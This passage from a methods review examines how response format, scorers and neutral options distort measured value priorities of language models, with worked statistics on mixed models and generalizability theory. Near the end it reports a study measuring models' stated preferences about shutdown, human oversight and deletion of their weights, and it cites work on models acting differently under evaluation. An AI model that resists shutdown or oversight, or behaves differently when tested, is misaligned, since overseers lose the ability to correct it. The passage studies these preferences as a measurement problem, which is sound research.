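- **Rating.** The model saw one response at a time and described its similarity to its own thoughts, using six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
- **Forced choice.** The model saw two responses and chose the one closer to what it would do or endorse. Every pair appeared in both orders.
- **Open answer.** The model saw no responses and wrote briefly what should be done and why.

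Ratings, forced choices and open answers could give different results even within one situation. GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. In forced choices, it preferred a different response in all eight comparisons. When it answered freely, it recommended seeing a divorce lawyer and making a plan.

The study's order-reversal rule counts a forced choice as stable only if the model picks the same response in both orders, and treats a result from a single order as merely diagnostic. Under its coverage rule, a configuration can support a finding only if it has usable data for at least 80% of the material, and for at least 80 situations, in every bank. Unreadable answers count as missing, not neutral. To generalise across banks, an effect must also be significant after correction for multiple tests, point the same way in at least three banks,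 and keep its direction when the researchers leave out any one bank.

Ratings predicted choices reasonably well. Among the ten configurations that met every requirement, the typical one chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting each tied rating as half. Ties may explain much of the shortfall from 100%. A model that rated both responses equally in 40% of situations and always chose the higher-rated one in the rest would score 80%.

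The researchers used a program that scores a text on each of Schwartz's ten values. For each configuration, they built one profile per format and compared the order of the values across formats. The median rank correlations were 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and open answers, and 0.50 between choices and open answers. For ratings and choices, individual configurations ranged from −0.38 to 0.95. With only ten values, a single correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so 0.43 would be weak evidence of a relationship for any one model. But the correlation between choices and open answers was positive in all 23 configurations that had both, so those two formats are clearly related.

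The table shows where each value ranked on average. The averages cover 18 configurations for ratings, 23 for choices and 34 for open answers.

| Value | Ratings | Forced choices | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conformity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Achievement | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Stimulation | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Tradition | 4 | 5 | 7 |
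| Hedonism | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Universalism | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Power | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Achievement moves the most, from near the bottom to fourth. One possible reason is that a choice adds to a value's score only if the chosen response supports that value more than the rejected one does, while an open answer adds to the score whenever it presents the value favorably. For example, a model that recommends rest for the sake of one's health, and adds that it will help one's career, raises the score for achievement without putting achievement first.

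The correlation of 0.73 between ratings and choices is also somewhat inflated. Both profiles use the same ready-made responses, which the program scored only once. If it mislabeled a response about security as one about conformity, the same error entered both profiles and made them more alike. Each open answer was a new text with its own scoring errors, so the three correlations reflect these errors as well as the effect of format.

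### Why no configuration earned one shared profile

Claiming that a model has a single value profile across formats would require evidence from individual situations as well as averages. The researchers tested whether the values in a model's open answer were more similar to those in the responses it had rated highly for the same situation than to those in the responses it had rated highly for a random situation from the same bank. They were more similar in all 18 configurations with enough data for an estimate, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 14 of them. The typical difference was small, at 0.07 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

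However, no configuration passed the coverage rule. The scoring program found no value in 47% of the open answers, and coverage of the open answers did not exceed 78% in any configuration. The study therefore leaves open whether models have different values in different formats, because the scoring program missed too much.

A further test compared each model's own open answer with the ready-made responses. It scored +1 if the model preferred its own answer in both orders, −1 if it preferred the ready-made response in both, and 0 if the orders disagreed. All 17 eligible configurations preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. This suggests that forced choices often require a model to pick between two responses it would not have recommended. But the models' own answers could be longer or more familiar in style, and models may prefer them for those reasons. Matching the two answers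 for length would help to separate these explanations.

### How researchers code open answers

Coding an open answer means deciding which course of action it recommends and which values it supports. The second decision is much harder. In a check of 200 open answers in *STONIC*, three people labeled each of the ten values as absent, supported, opposed, or mentioned without a clear direction. The annotators agreed 74% of the time on whether a value was present at all. Since most values are absent from most answers, much of that agreement would happen by chance. The chance-corrected agreement was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

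Automatic scorers also give different results. The study ran five on the same answers. Two first use a program to extract value statements from the text. One of these, the study's main scorer, then uses ValueLlama, a model that classifies whether the statements support or oppose each value. The other uses DeBERTa, a classifier that detects only whether a value is present. Two more apply DeBERTa directly to the answer, either sentence by sentence or as a whole. The fifth, FULCRA, estimates support for all ten values at once.

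| Scorer | Answers in which it found any value | Same top value as sentence-by-sentence DeBERTa | Leading value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, then ValueLlama | 53% | 31% | Benevolence |
| Extraction, then DeBERTa | 96% | 59% | Universalism |
| DeBERTa by sentence | 97% | – | Security |
| DeBERTa on whole answer | 97% | 82% | Security |
| FULCRA | 97% | 32% | Benevolence |

Universalism ranks first with one scorer and ninth with another, although both start from the same extracted statements. This is partly because the scorers measure different things. An answer that criticises power refers to power without supporting it, so a presence classifier and a support scorer can disagree and both be right. But some of the disagreement comes from scoring errors. The researchers examined eight answers in which ValueLlama detected no value and DeBERTa detected a strong one, and all eight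 contained an explicit value statement.

The scorers also differed in how well they agreed with the human annotators, measured as the chance that a scorer ranks a value that is present above one that is absent (50% is guessing). FULCRA reached 89% on the 91 answers for which its scores were available, extraction followed by DeBERTa reached 78%, and ValueLlama reached 59%. ValueLlama is meant to judge support for a value, not its presence, so the test doesn't quite suit it. Still, the rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.50 were calculated from its scores, and it agreed least with people about which values were present. FULCRA's weakness is that it found several values in nearly every answer, and its top two scores were usually almost tied.

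These problems don't show up in averages. All five scorers ranked the configurations almost identically on an overall consistency index, with correlations of at least 0.97 with the main scorer's ranking. But each version of the index included the same rating and choice data, so the agreement is weak evidence that the value labels were right.

Research on people has faced the same difficulty. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from chatbots with how they rated 29,347 replies. People who said they cared about an attribute favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not replies that scored higher on an automatic text measure of it. With only the text measure, stated preferences and ratings would have appeared unrelated.

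### Short choices and long arguments

Open answers also differ from choices in length. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2026) compared short and long formats in five small model families, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the short format, a model chose one of two actions in everyday dilemmas, and an algorithm for ranking players in team games was used to estimate how strongly the model preferred each of 301 values. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values it thought most appropriate. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared.

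The two rankings were only weakly related. In one example, Llama 3 8B was given the case of a computer technician who finds illegal content on a client's machine and wonders whether to report it. In the short format, the model consistently chose not to report it, which protected the client's privacy, but in the long format it often opened with arguments for reporting. The model seems to have changed its recommendation in this case, so the difference doesn't depend on fine distinctions between values.

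Noise explains part of the weak relationship. When Nair and Wang had models write the arguments again, the new value rankings often differed considerably from the old ones. A measure that correlates poorly with itself can't correlate strongly with anything else. The usual formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of short format × reliability of long format)

Reliability here is the correlation between two runs of the same format. The last column of the table gives the true correlation estimated with this formula, under the generous assumption that the short format is perfectly reliable. All figures are for the assistant versions of the models and ten arguments.

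| Model | Short with long | Long with repeated long | Short with long, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

These are rough estimates, and noise in the short format would push them higher. They suggest that random variation explains much of the mismatch, especially in the larger models, but probably not all of it. Besides differing in length, one format asks for a decision and the other for an ordered list of arguments, and the researchers calculated the rankings differently. GPT-4o's labels were fairly accurate. When a person checked 200 arguments, 94% of the values it had assigned were relevant, but it had found only about 73% of those it should have.

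Nair and Wang also found that rankings were more consistent across lengths for everyday dilemmas than for questions about public issues such as crime and automation. This may be a domain effect, or it may reflect the size of the public-issue set. That set had only 63 questions, so many of the 301 values would have appeared in just a few arguments, making their positions in the ranking noisier. Using equal numbers of questions in each domain would show which explanation is right.

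### Abstract statements and concrete conflicts

A format can also change how abstract the question is. Zhang and colleagues gave ten models a standard questionnaire of 40 short portraits, such as a person who thinks everyone should be treated equally. They then presented the models with conflicts between two values in public, professional and personal life, and the models answered in their own words. GPT-4o scored the responses in both settings on the same six-point scale. The researchers subtracted each model's average score from its score for each value to see which values gained or lost relative priority.

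On average, tradition rose by 0.78 points in concrete conflicts and benevolence by 0.64, and both rose in all ten models. Self-direction rose by 0.65, with increases in eight models. Conformity fell by 0.99 and power by 0.38, with decreases in nine models each, and universalism fell by 0.53, with decreases in eight. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a move from broad ideals to practical priorities. But a questionnaire item describes one value on its own, while each conflict sets that value against particular other values. Concreteness and conflict therefore changed together, and the design can't show which was responsible. A fairer test of abstractness would ask the model to choose between the same two values with and without a story.

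The same study comes close to comparing open answers with forced choices. In another condition, the models faced the same conflicts with instructions that forbade compromise and demanded an immediate, binding choice. Security rose by 0.58 points in all ten models, while tradition fell by 0.54 in nine. Tradition had gained when models moved from the questionnaire to open conflicts, and it lost most of that gain when they had to choose. But the instructions also included a warning that delay would cause systemic failure, and an emergency is a good reason to put security first. Adding a forced choice without the emergency would show how much of the change came from the format.

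Questionnaires ask about values in general. If a researcher used questionnaire items for family life and concrete cases for medicine, the shifts that Zhang and colleagues found between abstract and concrete questions could look like a domain effect. Their published shifts combine the three domains, so it isn't known whether concreteness matters more in one of them.

### What happens when models may stay neutral

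*Mind the Gap* directly tests the effect of offering neutral options. It compares the values that 24 models favoured in the abstract (stated preferences) with those behind their choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas (revealed preferences). To measure stated preferences, the researchers had the models compare 16 values in pairs, such as privacy against justice. The models had to pick a side in the forced version, while the expanded version also let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. The researchers then ranked the values using only the replies that picked a side.

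| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral options | Forced | Rose markedly, for example from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral options | Neutral options | Near zero or negative for many models |

Neutral options improved the stated rankings because they let models skip comparisons where they had no clear preference. The remaining comparisons better predicted what the models chose in the dilemmas. However, the forced version followed an earlier protocol with more varied questions, while the version with neutral options used five closely matched templates, so the change in wording may explain part of the improvement.

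When the dilemmas also included neutral options, some models rarely picked a side. Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time, and versions of Mistral's 8B model were neutral in nearly every dilemma. If a model is neutral in 90% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 300 choices are left to rank 16 values, and they come from the dilemmas that were easiest for the model. A near-zero correlation between that ranking and the model's stated values is then mainly a sign that the ranking is poor, not evidence that the model acts against those values.

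Neutral replies were also common in the abstract comparisons, making up between 48% and 100% of replies depending on the model. Some of this may be response bias, because "equal" and "it depends" were always the third and fourth options, so a model that tends to pick the last option would have looked undecided. Studies that offer neutral options should rotate them through all positions.

How often models stay neutral also depends on the question. When Huang asked models what they would do, nearly all the free-text replies chose one course of action. Didenko and colleagues cite spot checks from a study of cultural values in which five of six open answers by GPT-4 were balanced between the two sides. The wording may explain the difference, since "What would you do?" calls for a decision, while a model can answer "Which value matters more?" by discussing both values. This explanation needs a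 direct test because the models and topics also differed, but it is a good reason to ask the same question in every format.

### Evidence that formats agree

Earlier studies disagree on whether models answer differently in multiple-choice and open formats. According to Nair and Wang, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models' answers to political questions differed between the two. Didenko and colleagues cite *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) for the finding that models were relatively consistent across them. Studies also disagree on the direction of any change. *Mind the Gap* cites work in which models moved from protective values towards personal ones once they no longer had to choose between two options, while the research that Didenko and colleagues review includes both stronger and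 weaker effects in open answers.

The finding of consistency should be taken seriously, and newer evidence partly supports it. In Huang's study, stances expressed in free text correlated strongly with those from balanced yes-or-no questions. In *STONIC*, ratings predicted choices in every bank for all 17 configurations with usable data. Both results concern which course of action a model prefers, while the weak correlations mostly come from comparing rankings of values that a program or another model inferred from text.

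A model can recommend the same action in both formats but give different reasons for it, so the recommendations match while the value profiles differ. In one answer, it might advise telling the brother the truth because honesty matters, and in the other because he could lose his savings. This probably explains some of the conflict between the studies, though not the computer technician case, where the recommendation changed. Huang's dilemmas also had two clear courses of action, which makes agreement more likely than in an open-ended request for advice.

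### Separating format from scorer

When a forced choice and an open answer give different results, the model may have responded differently or the scorer may have misread the answer. An intermediate format helps to tell these apart. Researchers can pose each scenario in three ways:

1. Show the two options and ask for a letter.
2. Show the two options and ask for a reply in the model's own words.
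3. Show no options and ask for a reply in the model's own words.

Coders then record which course each written reply recommends, including "neither" and "no commitment". A difference between the first and second versions comes mostly from the freedom to qualify the answer. A difference between the second and third comes from seeing the options. Because the same coders handle both sets of written replies, their general habits can't explain a difference between the two sets.

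Researchers who also want to code the values in open answers should run at least two scorers on the same answers. Because the text is identical, any change in the ranking comes from the scorer. If switching scorers changes the gap between medicine and business as much as switching formats does, the study can't attribute the gap to either the format or the domain.

A scorer can also create a false gap between domains. Suppose half of a model's answers in each of two domains, medicine and business, support honesty. The scorer detects 90% of these in medicine, where models often mention "telling the patient the truth", but only 60% in business, where they write about "keeping stakeholders informed". In both domains, it also wrongly detects honesty in 5% of the other answers. It would then count 47.5% of medical answers and 32.5% of business answers as supporting honesty, a gap of 15 percentage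 points when the true gap is zero.

Human coding of a sample from each domain can correct this. Let s be the share of supporting answers that the scorer detects, f the share of other answers in which it wrongly finds the value, and p the true share of supporting answers. Then:

- Observed share = s × p + f × (1 − p)
- True share p = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.475 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) and (0.325 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) both equal 0.50, so the gap disappears. The correction needs separate estimates of s and f for each domain. With 100 human-coded supporting answers per domain, the margin of error for s would be about 6 points in medicine and 10 in business, so a small corrected gap would remain uncertain. The correction also assumes that the human coders are right, which is optimistic when they agree only moderately with each other.

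### Counting refusals and neutral replies by domain

Most studies leave out neutral replies, refusals and unreadable answers before calculating value priorities. This is risky if such replies are more common in one domain than in another. In the invented results below, a model answered 100 dilemmas in each domain and could say "it depends".

| | Medicine | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Chose candour | 30 | 55 |
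| Chose confidentiality | 10 | 25 |
| "It depends" | 60 | 20 |
| Candour as a share of all replies | 30% | 55% |
| Candour as a share of decisive replies | 75% | 69% |
| Possible range under forced choice | 30–90% | 55–75% |

The model seems slightly more candid in medicine if the researcher drops the neutral replies, and much less candid if the researcher keeps them in the total. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The last row shows what a forced choice could have produced if all the neutral cases had gone one way or the other and the decisive answers had stayed the same. The medical range is so wide that these data can't show in which domain the model would seem more candid under a forced choice. The clearest result is that the model leaves three times as many dilemmas undecided in medicine as in the other domain. This is worth reporting separately, since a hospital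 might well care more about it than about the 75%.

*Mind the Gap* reports neutrality for each model but not for each domain, although its dilemmas cover nine domains, including healthcare and education. A breakdown by domain would show whether neutral replies cluster in some domains.

Refusals, neutral replies and unreadable answers need separate counts because they have different causes. A neutral reply such as "It depends" answers the question, a refusal may reflect safety training, and an unreadable answer is often just a formatting failure. In *STONIC*, the assistant version of Ministral 3 14B always gave usable ratings but never usable choices, while Mistral Nemo's always gave usable choices but gave usable ratings only 5% of the time. Neither pattern is evidence about the models' values. A comparison of formats can include only models that produced usable answers in both, and these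 may not be typical of the rest. Comparisons between domains have the same problem, because long medical scenarios might cause more formatting failures than short family ones.

### Crossing format with domain

A study that tests format and domain together can proceed as follows:

1. **Use the same matched scenarios in every format.** Otherwise, a change in scenarios could look like an effect of format.
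2. **Ask the same question.** "What should the doctor do?" works for a forced choice, a choice with neutral options and an open answer. For ratings, the model can judge how far the doctor should take each course.
3. **Balance within each format.** In addition to the usual controls for order, labels and wording, researchers should rotate neutral options and run rating scales in both directions.
4. **Start a new conversation for each question.** A model that has already chosen an option may defend it when it answers freely.
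5. **Convert the answers to a common outcome.** For each scenario, record whether the model favoured candour, confidentiality or neither. With ratings, the higher-rated course counts as favoured and a tie as neither. With open answers, coders record the recommended course before anyone codes values.
6. **Repeat each format.** Agreement between two runs or two wordings in the same format shows how much agreement to expect between formats.
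7. **Calculate the domain gap separately for each format.** Report it with the shares of neutral replies, refusals, unreadable answers and recommendations of a third course.

*STONIC* found that the leading value in open answers was benevolence for social situations, security for AI risk and short moral choices, and conformity for everyday dilemmas. These differences could be domain effects, but the scenario banks also differ in author, length and style, and the study used only one format and one scorer for this comparison. A domain effect would be more convincing if the same scenarios, matched across domains, showed the same pattern in balanced choices.

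### When only one format shows a gap

A comparison of formats should first test whether they disagree. Suppose forced choice gives a domain gap of 12 points with a margin of error of 8, and open answers give a gap of 6 points with a margin of 9. Only the first gap is statistically significant, but the difference between the gaps is 6 points with a margin of about 12 if the two estimates are independent, so the data are compatible with the same gap in both formats. Since both formats use the same scenarios, a better analysis calculates the difference between the two gaps for each skeleton and then averages these differences.

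If the gap between domains appears only in forced choices, the neutral replies often explain it. Suppose a model chooses candour in 70% of medical cases and 50% of business cases when forced to choose. When it may also answer "it depends", it does so in 60% of cases in both domains, and chooses candour in 20% and confidentiality in 20%. The whole gap then lies in cases where the model answers "it depends" if allowed. The gap may still reflect a stable tendency if it persists when the wording and option order change. It matters for an automated agent that must either send a message or withhold it, and much less for a chatbot that can explain both sides.

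A gap that appears only in the values coded from open answers is weaker evidence. If the model recommends telling the brother equally often in medicine and business but mentions honesty more often in medicine, its reasons or vocabulary differ, but its priorities may not. If the recommendations differ too, the next step is to check how often the model suggested a third option in each domain. If the doctor can offer a hearing test but the adviser has no equivalent, the gap comes from the scenarios.

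A model may rate candour higher in medicine than in another domain but make the same choice in both. Ratings involve no trade-off, so a difference in ratings alone doesn't show a difference in priorities. It can still reveal a leaning that forced choices miss, because they can't show much difference when the model already chooses candour 98% of the time in both domains.

It is best to name the response format in the claim, for example "the model favours candour more in medicine when it has to choose", and to give most weight to results from the format that resembles the intended use.

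## Estimating how much of the variation belongs to the domain

Swapping the options, rewording the scenario and changing the response format are separate tests of a domain gap. A single statistical analysis of all the answers can estimate how large the gap is, how much each surface factor changes it, and how much of it would recur with new scenarios. Researchers can use a mixed model for one value pair and generalizability theory for a whole ranking of values. Psychologists developed generalizability theory to find out how much test scores depend on the conditions of testing.

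### A mixed model for one value pair

Suppose a study sets candour against confidentiality in medicine and finance. The model answers every scenario in both option orders and in two formats. In one format it picks a letter, and in the other it sees the same two options but replies in its own words, so option order matters in both. Let Y be 1 if an answer favours candour and 0 if it favours confidentiality. (Refusals and neutral replies need their own analysis.) The model for the log-odds of a candid answer is:

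log-odds(Y = 1) = β₀ + β_D·D + β_O·O + β_F·F + β_DO·D·O + β_DF·D·F + β_OF·O·F + s + w + g·D

The terms are:

- **D** is +½ for medicine and −½ for finance.
- **O** is +½ if the candid option comes first and −½ if it comes second.
- **F** is +½ for a letter and −½ for a written reply.
- **s** is how far a scenario departs from the average of its domain.
- **w** is how far a wording departs from the average wording, in both domains alike.
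- **g** is how much a wording widens or narrows the gap between the domains.

Each β is a fixed effect, a single number that the analysis estimates. The terms s, w and g are random effects. Each scenario has its own s and each wording has its own w and g, and the analysis estimates how widely these vary. Random effects suit factors whose levels are a sample from a larger set. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random for this reason, but treats the language models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately.

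Scenarios are nested in domains, so each scenario belongs to only one domain. If the writer filled in the same skeleton for both domains, the statistical model also needs a random effect for the skeleton, which its medical and financial versions share. The analysis can then compare the domains within each skeleton, which usually gives a more precise estimate.

The domain effect is β_D, the gap in log-odds between medicine and finance, averaged over the two orders and the two formats. It has this meaning only because the codes are +½ and −½. Much statistical software codes factors as 0 and 1 by default, and β_D is then the gap for whichever order and format have the code 0. In the first section's example, order affects only medicine, where 78% of choices are honest with the honest option first and 38% with it second, against 58% in both orders for business. With codes of ±½, the domain effect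 is 0.07, which is close to zero. With 0 for "honest option second", it is −0.81, which looks like a strong preference for honesty in business.

The interactions β_DO and β_DF measure how much the gap changes with option order and format, so they count against a domain effect. With ±½ codes, the gap is β_D + ½β_DO when the candid option comes first and β_D − ½β_DO when it comes second. The gap therefore changes direction if |β_DO| is more than twice |β_D|. In the example, β_DO is 1.76, so the gap is +0.94 in one order and −0.81 in the other. The spread of g measures how much the gap changes with wording. If g has a standard deviation of 0.5 and β_D is 0.3, more than a quarter of possible wordings would reverse the gap.

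The other surface terms, β_O, β_F and β_OF, don't count against it because they describe effects that are equally strong in both domains. In the earlier example of constant susceptibility to order, the effects of 24 points at a tie and 5 points at a strong stance are both 1 unit of log-odds. A study would therefore report an interaction between order and domain if it analysed the percentages, but not if it used log-odds.

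*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar statistical model to study how group discussion changes moral judgments. Six language models rated dilemmas about harming some people to help more, both alone and after discussion in small groups. On average, discussion raised approval of the harmful act by 0.31 units of log-odds. When the analysis included an interaction with the type of dilemma, the rise was 0.59 for direct harm, and there was no significant change for indirect harm. The statistical model lets baseline approval vary between dilemmas but not the effect of discussion, so the standard errors may be too small for a claim about new dilemmas. A domain study has the same problem if it includes w but leaves out g.

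Scenarios should be modeled as a random effect if the claim is about a whole domain, such as "the model is more candid in medicine", but not if it is only about the scenarios tested, such as "the model is more candid in these 20 medical scenarios". In a report from NIST, the US standards institute, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions that the benchmark could have included. They recommend mixed models partly because these also estimate the difficulty of each item.

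### Repeated answers and new scenarios

Repeated answers to one scenario are not independent evidence, because in the mixed model they share the same scenario effect s. If s has variance σ²_s and repeated answers have variance σ²_e within a scenario, the average of n scenarios with r answers each has variance σ²_s/n + σ²_e/(nr), and increasing r reduces only the second term.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much less precise a score becomes when test problems share templates. The data included school mathematics problems that other researchers had generated by changing the names and numbers in templates. A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, an ordinary 95% confidence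 interval, which treats the 100 problems as independent, contained the right score only 51% of the time.

The loss of precision depends on how similar the related items are. The correlation was about 0.74 between mathematics problems from one template, but only about 0.04 between programming tasks from one software project. Drawing 40 programming tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Variants of one skeleton probably correlate more like the mathematics problems, since they share a plot as well as a value pair, but this should be checked in a pilot.

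A pilot also helps when the main study has few scenarios. Qiu widened the ordinary intervals by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation from a pilot on other questions. This raised coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated designs. Resampling whole templates from the evaluated set itself, a common alternative, gave only 85% coverage with ten templates, which are too few to estimate how much templates vary. The pilot must use different material from the main study. In Qiu's first attempt, 28 to 37 of the roughly 35 original questions behind the pilot also appeared in the test data in an easier or harder version. A value study would have the same problem if the medical version of a skeleton were in the pilot and the financial version in the main study.

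Some studies treat the item as the unit of analysis, as *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) does in its main tests on 20 items. On many leaderboards, the uncertainty intervals still reflect only variation between reruns. When Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, the published intervals separated four of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. No pair remained separate after Messing also allowed for variation from new tasks and from the software used to run the models.

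### Partial pooling when some domains have few scenarios

A study of nine or ten domains usually has more scenarios in some than in others. A domain with few scenarios can easily top the table by luck. Partial pooling reduces this risk by treating the domains as a sample from a common distribution and moving each domain's average towards the overall average. The less information a domain has, the further it moves:

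Pooled deviation = observed deviation × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true domain averages, σ is the standard deviation between scenarios within a domain, and n is the number of scenarios. Suppose τ is 5 points and σ is 25. Suppose also that the model scores 20 points above its average for candor in family life, based on five scenarios, and 8 points above it in medicine, based on 100. For family life, the multiplier is 25 / (25 + 125), or one sixth, so the estimate falls to 3.3 points. For medicine, it is 25 / (25 + 6.25), or 0.8, so the estimate falls to 6.4 points, and the model is now estimated to be more candid in medicine than in family life.

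A mixed model does this pooling automatically if domain is a random effect. Pooling works poorly with only two or three domains, because they give little information about τ. It also pulls the estimate for a truly exceptional domain toward the overall mean, and it can't correct a biased set of scenarios. If all 100 medical scenarios have high stakes, nearly all of the resulting error will remain after pooling.

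### Generalizability theory

A mixed model for one value pair estimates a single gap, but a study that ranks many values produces a profile for each domain, which is a set of scores showing which values the language model favours there. We then need to know how much of the difference between profiles would recur if another researcher wrote the scenarios and chose the wordings and formats.

In generalizability theory, a researcher first divides the variation in scores into variance components, one for what the study is trying to measure and one for each source of error, such as scenarios or formats. These sources of error are called facets. The researcher then uses the components to predict how reliable other designs would be, including untested ones.

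The example below is invented. One language model answers questions about many values in several domains.

| Component | Variance | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-by-value | 0.04 | Value profiles between domains, across all scenarios, wordings and formats |
| Scenario | 0.10 | Value profiles between scenarios in the same domain |
| Wording | 0.02 | Differences between the domains' profiles, from one wording to another |
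| Format | 0.06 | Differences between the domains' profiles, from one format to another |
| Residual | 0.20 | Repeated answers, and everything the other components leave out |

The wording and format components include only effects that differ between domains. If a format raises honesty by the same amount in every domain, the effect cancels in comparisons between domains. The wording component therefore differs from the stability score that Libert and colleagues calculate for paraphrases, which counts any change in the answer.

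The generalizability coefficient is the domain-by-value variance divided by itself plus the error variance. Averaging reduces each source of error by the number of levels the study averages over:

G = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.10/n_s + 0.02/n_w + 0.06/n_f + 0.20/(n_s × n_w × n_f × n_r))

The letters s, w, f and r are the numbers of scenarios per domain, wordings, formats and repeats. With one of each, G is 0.04 / 0.42, or about 0.10. About nine tenths of the variation in the measured profiles would then be specific to that scenario, wording, format and answer. With ten scenarios, three wordings, three formats and five repeats, the error terms are 0.0100, 0.0067, 0.0200 and 0.0004, and G is 0.04 / 0.0771, or 0.52.

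The same formula shows which improvement would help most.

| Change from the design with G = 0.52 | New coefficient |
|---|---|
| Ten repeats instead of five | 0.52 |
| Six wordings instead of three | 0.54 |
| 20 scenarios instead of ten | 0.56 |
| Six formats instead of three | 0.60 |
| Unlimited scenarios | 0.60 |

Adding repeats helps very little, even though the residual is the largest variance component, because the study already averages over 450 answers for each value in each domain. Adding three formats helps as much as adding an unlimited number of scenarios. This ranking would change if the variance components were different, so researchers should estimate the components for their own studies.

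These invented values are not extreme. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, had 11 models rate 189 interviews for symptoms of depression, crossing the models with five wordings and several formats. Stable differences between patients explained 10.5% of the variation in scores, the choice of model explained 30.0%, and the interaction between model and format explained 15.8%. The reliability of a score was 0.11 with one model, wording, format and transcript version, and rose to only 0.53 after averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three formats. The study compared patients rather than domains, but it shows how much reliability depends on averaging over models, wordings and formats, even when the text being judged stays the same.

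### Five ways of asking about the same preferences

The closest application to value priorities is a study of what models prefer for themselves. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and losing memory between conversations. Some researchers use answers to such questions as evidence about AI welfare, but their published findings disagree. The studies had used different models, outcomes and questions, so nobody could tell which of these differences caused the disagreement.

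Hung held the models and outcomes constant and varied only the instrument, or method of asking:

- a forced choice between two described situations
- a series of offers with a rising cost in numbers, to find the point at which the model stops accepting
- the same kind of series with the cost in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- a prediction of which situation the model would choose

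Every combination of model, instrument and outcome had five repeats, for a total of 11,400 answers. Because the instruments use different scales, Hung standardised the scores for each model and instrument before estimating the components.

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
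| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The model-by-outcome component (0.0279) covers differences between models' preferences that appear whichever instrument Hung used. The three-way component (0.1963) covers differences that change with the instrument. Together they make up the model-specific signal, 87.6% of which changed with the instrument.

The reliability of a model's profile follows from the same components. With five instruments and five repeats:

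G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.0279 / 0.0803 = 0.348

With one instrument and one repeat:

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.0279 / 0.5521 = 0.051

With a single instrument, even unlimited repeats would raise the coefficient only to 0.12 (0.0279 / 0.2242). In the full design, increasing the repeats from five to ten would raise it from 0.348 to 0.378, while using ten instruments instead would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

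These coefficients measure how a model differs from other models, so they leave out the preferences that the models share, which appear in the outcome component. A coefficient for how one model ranks the 15 outcomes, regardless of other models, should count shared preferences as signal and instrument-by-outcome variation as error. With the published components, it is (0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.2162 + 0.5087/5 + 0.3279/25), or 0.65, for the full design and 0.21 for one instrument and one repeat. The distinction also matters for domain studies, because if every model favours candour more in medicine, that is a domain effect even though it doesn't distinguish one model from another.

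The average also hides large differences between outcomes. The coefficient for differences between models was 0.89 for human oversight. It was zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation, because Hung could not separate any stable difference between models from noise. A domain study should report reliability for each value or value pair, since a low average may include a few reliable results.

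Several limits make 87.6% a poor estimate of how much format matters for value priorities:

- **Models.** The analysis needed a score in every cell, so Hung had to drop three of the eight models. One was Claude Opus 4.8, which gave usable answers to 63.3% of the questions and put every exchange rate it gave at exactly zero.
- **Standardising.** This step sets the average differences between models and between instruments to zero, so the study has no information about overall levels.
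- **Instruments.** The five differ in what they ask as well as in format, and they are not five independent methods. Average scores from the forced choice and the prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two series of offers at 0.86, while the forced choice was almost unrelated to either series.
- **Subject.** The outcomes concern the model's own treatment, and the study did not vary domain, wording or deployment context.

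The finding itself is robust within the study. Leaving out any one instrument or model kept the share between 78% and 93%.

### What the same analysis finds in noise

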